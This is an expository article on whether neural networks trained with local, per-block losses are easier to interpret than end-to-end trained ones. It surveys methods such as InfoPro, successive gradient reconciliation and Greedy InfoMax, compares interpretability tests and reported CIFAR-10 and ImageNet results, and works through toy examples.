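# Are Networks Trained with Local Per-Block Objectives Easier to Interpret than End-to-End Ones?

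## What a local objective is, and what "easier to interpret" could mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these intermediate lists are called activations, and each whole list is called a hidden state, or internal representation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the network's output closer to known answers.

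Most networks are trained end to end, meaning that every layer is adjusted to reduce a single error measured at the final output. A smaller family of methods divides the network into blocks of one or more consecutive layers and trains each block on its own error measure. Researchers who work on these methods have often suggested that the resulting networks should be easier to understand, because the engineer knows in advance what task each block was given. Whether they are right depends on how much the task determines what the block computes, and on what counts as understanding.

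### Training with one loss and with many

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases, and training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these gradients. It works backwards from the loss at the output, using the chain rule to multiply in each layer's effect on the next. The gradient for a weight near the input therefore depends on the weights of every later layer. End-to-end training adjusts all layers using the gradient of one loss computed at the network's final output.

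A local objective is a loss computed at one block's output and used to train only that block and any small components the loss needs. Most methods add an auxiliary head, a small network that turns the block's hidden state into a prediction, because the hidden state may hold thousands of activations while the correct answer is one of ten classes. The loss measures the error in that prediction and is used to train the block and head together, and engineers usually discard the head after training. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021) also describes methods that need no head because their losses act directly on the hidden states, for instance by pushing apart those of images from different classes.

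The blocks still run in sequence, each taking the previous block's output as its input. Between blocks, a stop-gradient operation passes activations forward unchanged but makes backpropagation treat them as constants, so gradients don't cross the boundary. This is called gradient isolation. Backpropagation still runs within each block and its auxiliary head. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, express the contrast with end-to-end training in two formulas. End-to-end training minimises ℓ(f(x), y) over the training examples, where f is the whole network, x is the input and y is the correct answer. Layerwise training minimises a sum with one term per layer. Layer l contributes ℓ(f_l(StopGrad(z_{l−1})), y), where z_{l−1} is the hidden state that enters the layer and the loss includes the auxiliary head if there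 is one.

Baldi and Sadowski (2015) argue in *A Theory of Local Learning* that whether a learning rule is local is independent of whether it uses labels. A rule that uses labels is local if the label is available where the weight changes, and a rule without labels can be non-local. They also show that stacked layers that adjust themselves only from the activity on either side of each connection can form interesting representations, but cannot learn complex input-output functions unless information about the target reaches the deep layers. An auxiliary head with a classification loss supplies that information within the block.

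### A network with two weights

The difference is easiest to see in a network with one weight per block and no non-linear function. The input is 2 and the target is 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the hidden value is 1, and the second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient with respect to the prediction is the prediction minus the target. The first block also has an auxiliary head with a single weight of 1.

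Under end-to-end training, the error is 3 − 1 = 2. The input is 2, so a small increase in the first weight raises the hidden value by twice that amount, and the second weight then multiplies this change by 3. The gradient is therefore 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and the first weight should fall steeply. Under the local objective, the auxiliary head predicts 1 × 1 = 1, which matches the target, so the error and the gradient are both 0. The first block stays as it is even though the network's output is three times the target. The second block, whose loss is measured at the final output, has to make the whole correction.

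If training goes on in very small steps, both networks end up giving the correct output, with different weights inside.

| | End-to-end training | Local objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction used to train the first weight | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient for the first weight | 12 | 0 |
| Gradient for the second weight | 2 | 2 |
| First weight after training | about 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Second weight after training | about 2.96 | 1 |
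| Hidden value after training | about 0.34 | 1 |

*Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory on this mismatch. For a two-layer network, it defines ε as the gradient the final loss would send to the first layer minus the gradient the local loss actually sends. In the example, ε is 12. The paper's upper bound on the final loss after a training step contains a term that grows with the square of ε, so when the two gradients disagree strongly, the step isn't guaranteed to help. Training can still succeed, as in the example, where the second block repairs the error by itself.

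The last row of the table shows why local training might make a network easier to interpret. In the locally trained network, the hidden value is already the answer, and the second block just copies it. In the end-to-end network, the hidden value is 0.34, which means little without knowing that the next weight is 2.96. But the local loss would also be zero if the first weight were −0.5 and the auxiliary weight were −1, and then the hidden value would be −1. The local loss requires only that the head can recover the answer, whatever form the block holds it in.

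### Four tests of "easier to interpret"

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) defines interpretability as the extent to which people can examine and understand a model's inner workings, and distinguishes it from explainability, which describes from the outside how inputs relate to outputs. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) justify the distinction by noting that an explanation can satisfy its audience and still misdescribe the mechanism. But "understand the inner workings" is too loose to decide between two networks, because a network can do well on one aspect of it and badly on another. It covers at least four questions: whether an observer can decode a block's output, whether single units have one meaning, whether blocks have distinct roles, and whether explanations predict what happens when someone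 changes a part.

The decoding test usually uses a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen hidden state. If a probe can separate cats from dogs using only the activations after block three, then the distinction is present there in a simple form. This test takes the least work of the four, but it is also the most likely to favour local training, because a block trained through a linear auxiliary head has already been trained to make classes linearly separable. *LocalProp* (2026), which describes a method for training image models block by block, reports that, as expected, classes become linearly separable early in the network and then improve little, while under full backpropagation they keep improving with depth. Probes also have a more general weakness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes information that is present in a hidden state from information that the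 network uses, and a probe detects only whether the information is present.

The single-unit test checks whether each neuron is monosemantic, responding to one recognizable concept, or polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones. Seet and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over an overlapping set of them. No neuron can then be labeled with a single concept, even if a probe can read every feature accurately. A neuron that can be labeled this way may still carry information beyond its concept, a problem known as leakage.

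The role test can also be applied to blocks instead of neurons. A block's role is the part of the whole computation that it performs, which may differ from the task its loss specifies. If ten blocks are all trained to classify the image, we cannot tell from their shared loss how they divide the work, or whether they divide it at all. End-to-end networks can develop a division of labour that nobody specified, which Sakamoto and Sato call layer-role differentiation. Seet and colleagues borrow two relevant terms from the philosophy of biology: decomposition, which breaks a capacity into sub-functions, and localisation, which assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. Cutting a network into blocks creates the parts but does not guarantee that each one performs a recognisable sub-function.

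The intervention test is the most demanding. An explanation of a network should predict what will happen if someone changes part of it, and an experimenter can check the prediction by making the change. In activation patching, the experimenter overwrites part of a hidden state with the value it takes on a different input, and measures whether the network's behaviour changes. Researchers use such experiments to find circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Seet and colleagues cite a formal version of this test by Geiger and colleagues, in which an explanation is a simplified causal model and counts as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of swapping internal values between inputs.

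Suppose we explain the first block of the two-weight network by saying that the hidden value is the network's estimate of the answer. After local training, this explanation passes the test, because changing the hidden value to 4 makes the output 4. At the start of training it fails, because the second weight is still 3 and the same change makes the output 12. The first block, its auxiliary head and its local loss are identical in both cases, so how a block's own head uses its output doesn't determine how the rest of the network uses it. The head has also usually been removed by the time anyone examines the finished network.

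### The case for local objectives

Duan and Príncipe make the fullest case for local objectives. They argue that end-to-end training, because it has to optimise the model as a whole, produces a "black box" that is hard to debug and yields little insight into the task. One problem they identify is that a user who wants a hidden layer to have a certain property can only add a penalty at the output, and the non-linear layers in between make the penalty's effect on that layer hard to control. A local loss acts on the layer itself, so they say it gives the user "full and direct control over the hidden representations", including the ability to inject side information into one block without sending it through the others. They also expect local training to bring the benefits of modular software, whose parts engineers can build, test and replace separately.

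Príncipe, Duan and two colleagues had already argued in *On Kernel Method-Based Connectionist Models and Supervised Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2018) that end-to-end training makes it practically impossible to trace poor performance to the layer responsible. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon reached a similar position from theory in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018). They observed that a global objective leaves the behaviour of the middle layers "only indirectly specified", whereas layerwise training can state an objective for each. They also hoped that a deep network built from a series of shallow problems would inherit some of the provable properties of shallow networks.

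Being able to control a representation does not mean understanding it. Duan and Príncipe list this gap as an open problem, noting that researchers have studied the hidden representations of end-to-end networks at length, but "little is known about those learned by modular training". The expectation of greater transparency came from the design of the methods. Sakamoto and Sato agree that layerwise training could let an engineer specify each layer's role and so produce more interpretable models, but they note that existing methods give every layer the same objective, which makes the roles uniform.

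In *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features*, Wu and Magdon-Ismail (2016) trained one neuron at a time, each on its own portion of the data. They reasoned that when all the neurons of a layer learn together, several features can mix within one neuron while other neurons compensate. On handwritten digits, the incoming weights of their neurons looked like recognizable digits, unlike those of the comparison network. This result is only weakly relevant to the single-unit test, because the weights were judged by eye and only in the first layer. The comparison network was also trained layer by layer, so the experiment did not compare local training with end-to-end training.

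Other papers use "interpretable" to describe something other than the finished network. Yang and colleagues use it in their title to describe their correction to the training procedure, which nudges neighbouring blocks towards agreement. Their experiments measure accuracy, memory use, training time and how much earlier updates help later layers. In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023) want each neuron to have a learning goal that a person can understand, and say that this approach prioritises the learning process over the resulting representation. Seet and colleagues argue for localised hardware, with less communication between more capable nodes, mostly by analogy with decision trees and other simple models. Modularity also doesn't require local losses. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2023) place neurons in an imaginary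 space and penalise long connections during training, which produces modules visible to the naked eye on simple tasks.

### A loss fixes what, not how

A basic objection to all of this is that a loss specifies what a block must achieve, but not how the block achieves it. The loss of an end-to-end network is also known, and knowing it doesn't explain how the network works. Dividing the network into blocks gives an observer more known losses, each covering a smaller part of the computation, but each loss still leaves the mechanism inside its block unexplained.

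In the simplest case, making the blocks thinner does not close this gap. If a block has a single linear layer W and a linear auxiliary head A, its hidden state is Wx and its prediction is AWx. Replacing W with MW and A with AM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the prediction the same for every input but makes each hidden unit a different mixture of the old ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) characterizes this freedom exactly for two-layer linear networks, and shows that broad classes of solutions to the same task allow nearly arbitrary hidden representations. A penalty on large weights narrows the choice but still permits every rotation, which is enough to scramble the meaning of single units. So a local classification loss pushes a block towards passing the decoding test, but in this linear case it does not help the block pass the single-unit test.

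Non-linear units break that exact symmetry, but networks can still solve the same task by different mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), small networks learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, the "Clock" method. Others, similar in structure, average the two points and work from the position of the midpoint, the "Pizza" method. It is impossible to tell which method a network uses from its answers on the training data alone. Which one appears depends on details such as the network's width and the strength of its attention mechanism, and some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once.

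How much this matters depends on the level of explanation one wants. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines Clock and Pizza networks and finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders, so at that more abstract level they use the same algorithm. Lower-level differences can still matter for safety, since, as *Math for AI safety* points out, two networks with equally low training loss may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training selected. All these networks were trained end to end, but they are relevant to local objectives because a block with a local loss is also a small network trained on a known task.

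The objection is weaker when the losses differ from block to block in an informative way. If one block is trained to detect edges and the next to detect wheels, we know much more about their roles than if both are trained to classify the image. Even then, those roles are predictions that experiments need to test.

### What a fair comparison needs

The natural way to test whether local objectives themselves make a network easier to interpret is to train two copies of the same architecture on the same data, one end to end and one in isolated blocks. Both copies should reach the same accuracy and be given the same interpretability tests.

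Architecture matters because size alone can change the result. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) finds that wider layers help local training catch up with end-to-end training in networks that learn without labels. Wider layers also have more neurons, and so presumably less need for superposition. Anyone who compared a wide, locally trained network with a narrow end-to-end one could easily mistake an effect of width for an effect of the loss. *The Price of Locality* (2026) varies the block size of a twelve-layer image network from one layer to twelve. This changes how far gradients travel, but it also changes the number of heads and optimizers (the routines that turn gradients into weight changes), because each block has its own. The ordinary backpropagation run in that study also uses a different loss, and serves only as a separate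 reference point.

Accuracy matters because a network that has learned less has less to explain. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* notes that local updates tend to discard information that later layers could have used. A hidden state may then look tidy only because it holds a crude summary of the image. Local training can match end-to-end accuracy, at least in easy cases. Duan and Príncipe list a ResNet-18, a standard image network, that reached 94.93% on the CIFAR-10 image set when trained as two modules and 94.91% when trained end to end. The gap is harder to close with many thin blocks.

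Two networks trained by the same method to equal accuracy can still differ. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through a common phase of 10,000 updates. At the end, their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but they disagreed on 2.7% of predictions, and a measure of the difference between their hidden states remained well above zero. A difference between one local network and one end-to-end network might be no larger than this variation, so the comparison needs several runs of each.

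Results also depend on which layer is measured and with which tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies language models that researchers gave a hidden quirk to test whether interpretability tools would find it. One such tool, the logit lens, applies the model's readout (the final linear map from a hidden state to word scores) to earlier hidden states. In a sixteen-layer model, it found almost nothing at layer 7 and much more at layers 14 and 15. Local training could change that pattern, because a head that predicts the next word after every block trains each hidden state to be readable by this kind of tool. A higher score in the middle of such a network would mean that the hidden states there are easier to decode, but it would not show whether later blocks use the information the tool reads.

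## Image classifiers trained one layer at a time

Belilovsky and colleagues trace the idea of building a network layer by layer to work by Ivakhnenko and Lapa in 1965. It became prominent in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton's group and then Yoshua Bengio's trained the layers of deep networks in order, without labels, and used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary end-to-end training. Researchers call this approach greedy because each layer is trained to lower its own loss, regardless of the effect on later layers. This early work provides little evidence about interpretability, since end-to-end training then readjusted every weight. By 2012, better training techniques had made the layer-by-layer stage unnecessary.

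In work presented in 2019, Belilovsky and colleagues dropped the end-to-end stage altogether. They trained one convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image) together with an auxiliary head, froze the layer, and trained the next one on its output with a new head. They tested the method on ImageNet, using 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With linear heads, an eight-layer network had the right class among its top five predictions for 79.7% of test images, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet, the end-to-end network that made deep learning famous in 2012. With deeper heads, they trained VGG-11, a standard eleven-layer network, to 67.6% accuracy on its first prediction, compared with 67.9% end to end. This close match depends on the deeper heads. For most layers, the gradient passed back through two extra hidden layers that the finished network doesn't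 contain, so what a layer learned depended partly on parts that nobody can inspect afterwards.

They also fitted linear probes after each layer of some five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Probe accuracy rose with depth. With linear heads, which directly reward linear separability, it rose fastest in the early layers and then levelled off. With deeper heads it rose more slowly but ended higher, so the classes were easier to read from the final layer even though those heads don't directly reward linear separability.

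The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, a new layer can do at least as well on the training data as the one before it, because it can pass its input through unchanged and reuse the old head. This result is less reassuring about interpretation than about accuracy, since a layer that only copies its input can match the previous layer's loss without having a role of its own.

### The same networks trained both ways

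Sakamoto and Sato trained three standard image networks on CIFAR-10, once end to end and once layer by layer. In the layerwise version, all the layers learned at the same time, but no gradients passed between them. ResNets have shortcuts that carry a signal around a few layers at a time, so their local unit was the smallest group of layers that one shortcut spans. The table gives test accuracy in percent when every loss was the usual classification loss.

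| Network | End to end | Layerwise, one-layer head | Layerwise, two-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| ResNet18 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| ResNet50 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

Moving from the shallowest network to the deepest raised accuracy by 3.2 points under end-to-end training and 0.6 points under layerwise training with one-layer heads. A different loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart, raised ResNet50's accuracy under both methods, but the gap between end-to-end training (96.3%) and layerwise training with two-layer heads (92.0%) stayed at 4.3 points. The networks being compared therefore share an architecture and training data but differ in accuracy, and some of the differences inside them may exist only because one has learned less.

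In the end-to-end ResNet50, linear probe accuracy climbed gradually from layer to layer. In the layerwise one, it jumped within the first few blocks and then stayed flat. The later blocks added almost nothing that a linear probe could detect, so the layerwise network was in effect shallower. Both networks ended up separating the training images perfectly, but the end-to-end network did better on new ones. Local training therefore does better on the decoding test in the early layers but worse at the end.

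To test whether those later blocks would do more with a better objective, Sakamoto and Sato froze the early blocks and retrained everything after the start of the plateau end to end. Accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.8%, while a network trained end to end throughout reached 94.8%. They infer that the early blocks had discarded information about the image that the later ones needed. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, since the information might have survived in a form that the retrained blocks couldn't easily use.

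### Measuring what a layer keeps

To look at the loss of information more directly, Sakamoto and Sato turned to the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. It relies on mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Call the image X, its label Y and a hidden state Z. The theory says that a good hidden state minimises

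I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β is a positive number that sets the trade-off. In plain terms, the network should forget everything about the image except what helps to name it. No layer can add information about the label that its input lacked, so

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z₁) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Z_L),

where Z₁ to Z_L are the hidden states from first to last. Whatever the first layer loses is gone for good.

Mutual information is very hard to estimate for long lists of activations, and it can be infinite between an image and a hidden state computed from it without randomness. Sakamoto and Sato therefore used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead. For m images, one table, K₁, records how similar each pair of images is, and a second, K₂, records how similar their hidden states are. HSIC is estimated by Tr(K₁HK₂H)/(m−1)², where H subtracts the averages and the trace, Tr, amounts to multiplying the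 two adjusted tables entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when pairs that are unusually alike in one table are also unusually alike in the other. Replacing the images in K₁ with their labels gives the dependence between hidden states and labels. The experiments used a normalised version, which in theory equals a variant of mutual information.

The middle layers of the end-to-end networks depended more strongly on the labels than those of the layerwise networks, even though linear probes separated the classes less well there. A hidden state can therefore contain a lot of information about the class and still get a low probe score, if that information isn't arranged so that a linear classifier can use it.

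By the same measure, the two training methods looked much the same on handwritten digits in LeNet5, a small five-layer network. On CIFAR-10, LeNet5 reached 62.5% accuracy when trained end to end and 59.2% when trained layerwise. In the layerwise version, the first layer's dependence on both image and label rose early in training and then fell, which is odd because that layer's own loss used the labels throughout.

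### Two rings that collapse onto a line

Sakamoto and Sato explain this fall with a toy problem. The data are points in a plane, scattered around two rings with the same centre. Points of class +1 lie on the outer ring, at radius 3, mostly on the right, and points of class −1 lie on the inner ring, at radius 1, mostly on the left. Both rings have some points all the way round, so horizontal position predicts the class well but not perfectly. Distance from the centre separates the classes completely.

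The first layer multiplies each point x by a 2 × 2 matrix W, with no non-linear function. Its auxiliary head is a vector v of length one, and the sign of v·Wx gives the predicted class. The loss is the usual one for two classes plus a penalty, λ‖W‖², on large weights. In the paper's simplified form, the gradient for W is proportional to

−Σ yᵢ v xᵢᵀ + 2λW,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and the sum runs over the training points.

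The data enter this formula only through the sum of yᵢxᵢ. This sum is a vector to the right, because the points of class +1 are on average to the right of the centre, and those of class −1, which are multiplied by −1, are on average to the left. The vertical parts cancel because each ring is symmetric about the horizontal axis. The data therefore affect only the first column of W, which multiplies horizontal position. The penalty shrinks the second column, which multiplies vertical position, to zero.

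The points at the top of the two rings, (0, 3) and (0, 1), belong to different classes, and a later layer could tell them apart by their distance from the centre. Once the second column of W is zero, W maps both points to zero and no later layer can separate them. End-to-end training could have kept both coordinates, because its loss is computed after the non-linear layers that would use them.

The collapsed layer is very easy to interpret because its output is horizontal position times a constant, which anyone could guess from its loss and the data. But it is also the layer where the network goes wrong. In this example, local training makes a layer easier to interpret by removing information that a simple head cannot use.

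The toy problem requires a linear layer, a linear head and a weight penalty, and real networks are less restricted. When Sakamoto and Sato gave LeNet5's first layer a two-layer head, the odd fall disappeared. With two-layer heads, ResNet50 still scored more than four points below its end-to-end version, so either larger networks lose information in less obvious ways or something else is also missing.

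### Identical losses and uniform roles

The term layer-role differentiation is based on results from ResNet18, where the layers near the output behaved differently under the two methods. End-to-end training reduced the middle layers' dependence on both the image and the label. Near the output, it slightly reduced dependence on the image but kept dependence on the label high, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. Layerwise training reduced both kinds of dependence in the middle layers and near the output.

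The curves are fairly weak evidence about layers' roles in the sense that matters for interpretation. They show that end-to-end layers treat information differently at different depths, but not what any layer computes or what would happen if someone changed it. The layerwise network's blocks could also be learning different features even though its curves are uniform.

Even so, the result counts against the usual hope for local objectives. Sakamoto and Sato suggested that engineers could give each layer its own role, but that would require a different loss for each layer, and all the layers here had the same loss. Sakamoto and Sato considered making the layers differ by using Forward-Forward, a method that withholds part of each layer's output from the next layer, but its accuracy fell as they added layers.

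Making the middle layers easier to read may also make the final layer worse. Nicholas Frosst and colleagues found earlier that networks classify better when their hidden layers keep the classes entangled, with images of different classes close together. Sakamoto and Sato measure how much a hidden state depends on the label, and they prove that when this dependence falls, a lower bound on entanglement rises. If entanglement does help, a local loss that separates the classes in every layer makes the middle layers easier to probe but the final layer less accurate.

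### Losses that keep more of the image

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, found that greedily trained blocks discard too much information and tried rewarding them for keeping more. They split a ResNet-32 into equal blocks and gave each a linear classification head. To estimate how much each hidden state retained about the image and the label, they trained a decoder to rebuild the image from it and a separate network to classify from it. In the end-to-end network, information about the label stayed constant through the layers while information about the image declined gradually. In the greedy networks, both dropped sharply in the first few blocks. They call this information collapse, and attribute it to early blocks that are too small to extract everything relevant and aren't trained to pass on what they can't use. Researchers working on language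 models call a similar problem representation myopia.

Their remedy, InfoPro, gives each block except the last a loss with two parts. The first is the error in reconstructing the original image from the block's output. The second is either a classification loss or a contrastive loss, which trains the block to produce similar outputs for images of the same class. The table gives CIFAR-10 test error in percent. End-to-end training had an error of 7.37%.

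| Local training of ResNet-32 | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 10.30 | 16.07 | 21.19 | 24.59 |
| Larger head | 8.69 | 11.48 | 14.17 | 16.21 |
| Larger head, with reconstruction | 8.13 | 8.64 | 11.40 | 14.23 |
| Larger head, with reconstruction and contrastive loss | 7.76 | 8.58 | 11.13 | 12.75 |

At sixteen blocks, the full method closes about two-thirds of the gap to end-to-end training, but most of that improvement comes from the larger head. Reconstruction narrows the gap by another two points, and the contrastive loss by another one and a half. Sakamoto and Sato tried a related idea, adding a reward for dependence on the image, measured by HSIC, to every layer's loss in ResNet18. Dependence rose in every layer, but accuracy fell, and a weaker reward didn't help either. A layer can preserve all the information in its input by copying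 it, without learning anything, and giving every layer the same reward leaves their roles as uniform as before.

InfoPro comes closer to assigning roles to blocks, because the balance between the two parts of its objective can vary with depth. Wang and colleagues found that an early block did best with little weight on classification, which let more information pass forward, while a later block did best with more weight on classification. An engineer who sets these weights knows roughly which blocks mainly carry information and which mainly sort it into classes. But a hidden state from which a decoder can rebuild the image must hold colours, backgrounds and textures as well as evidence about the class, so its contents are presumably harder to summarize than those of a greedy block.

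### What later layers do for earlier ones

All these methods are based on the idea that the early layer loses information. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that a layer trained too greedily also learns worse features, because it is fitted to patterns that are too complex for it. When later layers train at the same time, they fit the complex patterns instead, and the early layer's features become simpler and more accurate.

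They illustrate this with a polynomial. Suppose that the target is

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The natural way to learn it is in two stages. An early stage computes x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later one combines the result with x₃² to make the small final term. But if the early stage trains alone and can only represent polynomials of degree four, it will look for the best fit of that degree to the whole target. The best fit could be something like

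(x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴.

Here a feature that should depend only on x₁ and x₂ also includes x₃. Multiplying out the bracket gives terms including 0.1x₃⁴, which is also part of the target's final term, so including x₃ reduces the early stage's error. If a later stage is training as well, it learns the final term, and the early stage no longer has to fit it. Including x₃ then no longer reduces the early stage's error, and training moves the feature back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

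In this very simple case of leakage, greedy training causes the leakage and joint training removes it. If real networks behave like the polynomial, local objectives would do worse on the single-unit test, the opposite of what their advocates expect. In Wu and Magdon-Ismail's digit experiment, however, neurons trained one at a time had the cleaner-looking weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 epochs (passes through the training data), holding the next four fixed, until its filters stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together for another 120 epochs, the filters visibly improved again. This evidence is only suggestive, because holding later layers fixed differs from giving the first layer its own head, and the improvement is in how the filters look. In their main theorem, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training can efficiently learn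 a certain family of layered polynomials, using networks whose only non-linear function is squaring. They give reasons to doubt that layerwise training could do the same, but no proof.

Yang and colleagues try to restore some of this coordination without passing gradients between blocks. Their method, successive gradient reconciliation, works on neighbouring pairs of blocks. After the first block's update, it stores the gradient of that block's loss with respect to the block's output, which gives the direction in which training is pushing that output. When the second block trains, the method computes the gradient of the second block's loss with respect to the same output and adds the squared difference between the two gradients to that loss. This trains the second block to benefit from changes that the first block's own training will make anyway. The process repeats up the network.

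In a four-layer test network without the correction, updates to the earlier layers mostly failed to lower the losses of the third and fourth layers. With the correction, these updates lowered the fourth layer's loss in most epochs. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 split into two blocks reached 92.91% accuracy, compared with 92.82% when trained end to end. Split into sixteen blocks, it reached 85.65%, almost the same as InfoPro in the same tests, without needing a decoder.

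The paper's title calls the correction interpretable. Yang and colleagues prove that if neighbouring gradients agreed perfectly throughout the network, every local update would equal the end-to-end update. This suggests that a completely successful correction would remove the supposed advantage of local training, because the network would follow the same path through training as an end-to-end one and be exactly as hard to understand.

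### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*MAN++* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improves accuracy by letting blocks influence each other indirectly. It repeatedly blends weights from the start of the next block into each block's auxiliary head. No gradient crosses between blocks, but each head comes to resemble the part of the network that will use its block's output. This partly answers the objection that a block's own head may use its output differently from the rest of the network. *MAN++* reports accuracy on par with end-to-end training in image classification, object detection and scene segmentation. Blending alone helped only marginally because the features of neighbouring blocks differed too much, so the method also adds an adjustable correction. Evidently, blocks that share a loss can still learn different features, even if their information curves look alike.

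*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) takes the opposite approach to InfoPro by adding an information bottleneck term that makes each layer discard redundant information. With a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy is within one percentage point of end-to-end training. Its hidden states are more separable than those of the same method without the extra term. But this compares two versions of local training, so it shows only that the choice of local loss affects how easily classes can be decoded.

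*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (October 2026) comes closest to a new matched comparison of representations. Mansur and Zylberberg trained identical four-layer networks without labels, either one layer at a time or end to end. The loss was lower when two altered copies of an image produced matching features and when different features didn't repeat the same information. They chose the training settings to suit end-to-end training, so the comparison doesn't favour the layer-wise method. To measure accuracy, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the hidden states.

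Making every layer 32 times wider than standard raised accuracy by 14.76 points under greedy training and 7.97 points under end-to-end training, which put the greedy network ahead in all three runs. Part of the reversal came from a decline in the end-to-end network's accuracy. In one run it peaked at 77.43% after 260 epochs and finished at 75.39%, while the greedy network reached 78.29% and stayed close to that level. With a second loss function, end-to-end training kept a small lead even at the greatest width.

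Mansur and Zylberberg then measured how the four-layer networks arranged the ten classes. One measure was how evenly the differences between classes spread over independent directions in the hidden state, and the other was how large those differences were compared with the variation within each class. In the widest networks, greedy training scored better on both, and both scores rose with each added layer, whereas Sakamoto and Sato's layerwise networks had levelled off early. One possible reason is that a loss without labels puts less pressure on a layer to discard everything except the class. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing the early layers protects class structure that long end-to-end training on such a loss gradually degrades.

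This is the best evidence so far that a locally trained image network can match an end-to-end one in accuracy while its classes are easier to decode. It doesn't show that the network would do better on the single-unit test, because classes can be easy to decode from a hidden state whose individual neurons have no recognisable meaning.

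## Greedy InfoMax and Smooth InfoMax

A classification loss does little to make a block keep information about an image beyond its class. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) introduced Greedy InfoMax, which gives every block a loss that uses no labels and rewards it for keeping whatever neighbouring parts of the input have in common. A later variant, Smooth InfoMax, adds a second term to the loss to make hidden states easier to analyse. Its designers then measured whether the hidden states had changed as intended, which makes it an unusually direct test of whether local training helps interpretation.

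### Picking out the true neighbour

Ten milliseconds of speech have a lot in common with the next ten, because the same person is speaking and usually still making the same sound. They share much less with ten milliseconds from another recording. InfoNCE, a loss that Aäron van den Oord and colleagues devised in 2018, turns this difference into a multiple-choice test.

The network cuts the input into patches, and the block computes a hidden state z_t for the patch at position t. The candidates are z_{t+k}, the hidden state of the patch k steps further on, and the hidden states of some patches drawn at random. Each candidate z_j gets a score,

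f_k(z_j, z_t) = exp(z_jᵀ W_k z_t),

where W_k is a matrix of trained weights, with a separate matrix for each distance k. These matrices are the block's auxiliary head. The true neighbour's score divided by the sum of all the scores is the probability of picking it correctly. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data (E) and added up over the distances:

L = −Σ_k E[ log( f_k(z_{t+k}, z_t) / Σ_j f_k(z_j, z_t) ) ].

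Suppose there is one distance and four candidates, and z_jᵀ W_k z_t is 2 for the true neighbour and 1, 0 and 0 for the random patches. The scores are then 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add to 12.11. The probability of the right choice is 7.39/12.11 = 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. Guessing would give a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39.

The loss also sets a lower limit on mutual information. For one distance and N candidates,

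I(z_{t+k}; z_t) ≥ log N − L.

If 0.49 were the average loss in the example, neighbouring hidden states would share at least 1.39 − 0.49 = 0.90 nats of information, or about 1.3 bits. This lower bound can never exceed log N. In their image experiments, Löwe and colleagues used the true neighbour and 16 random patches in each test, so N was 17 and the bound could be at most about four bits. The final hidden state has 1,024 activations, so the loss does not determine most of what they encode.

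The objective also doesn't determine which shared information the block uses. The speaker's identity, the vowel and the hum of the room would all help. When Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) added InfoNCE to a language model's block in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, position and document identity were enough to satisfy it.

The formula also does not favour neurons with a single meaning, because any invertible mixing of the hidden units leaves every score unchanged if W_k changes to match. The same is true of a linear classification head.

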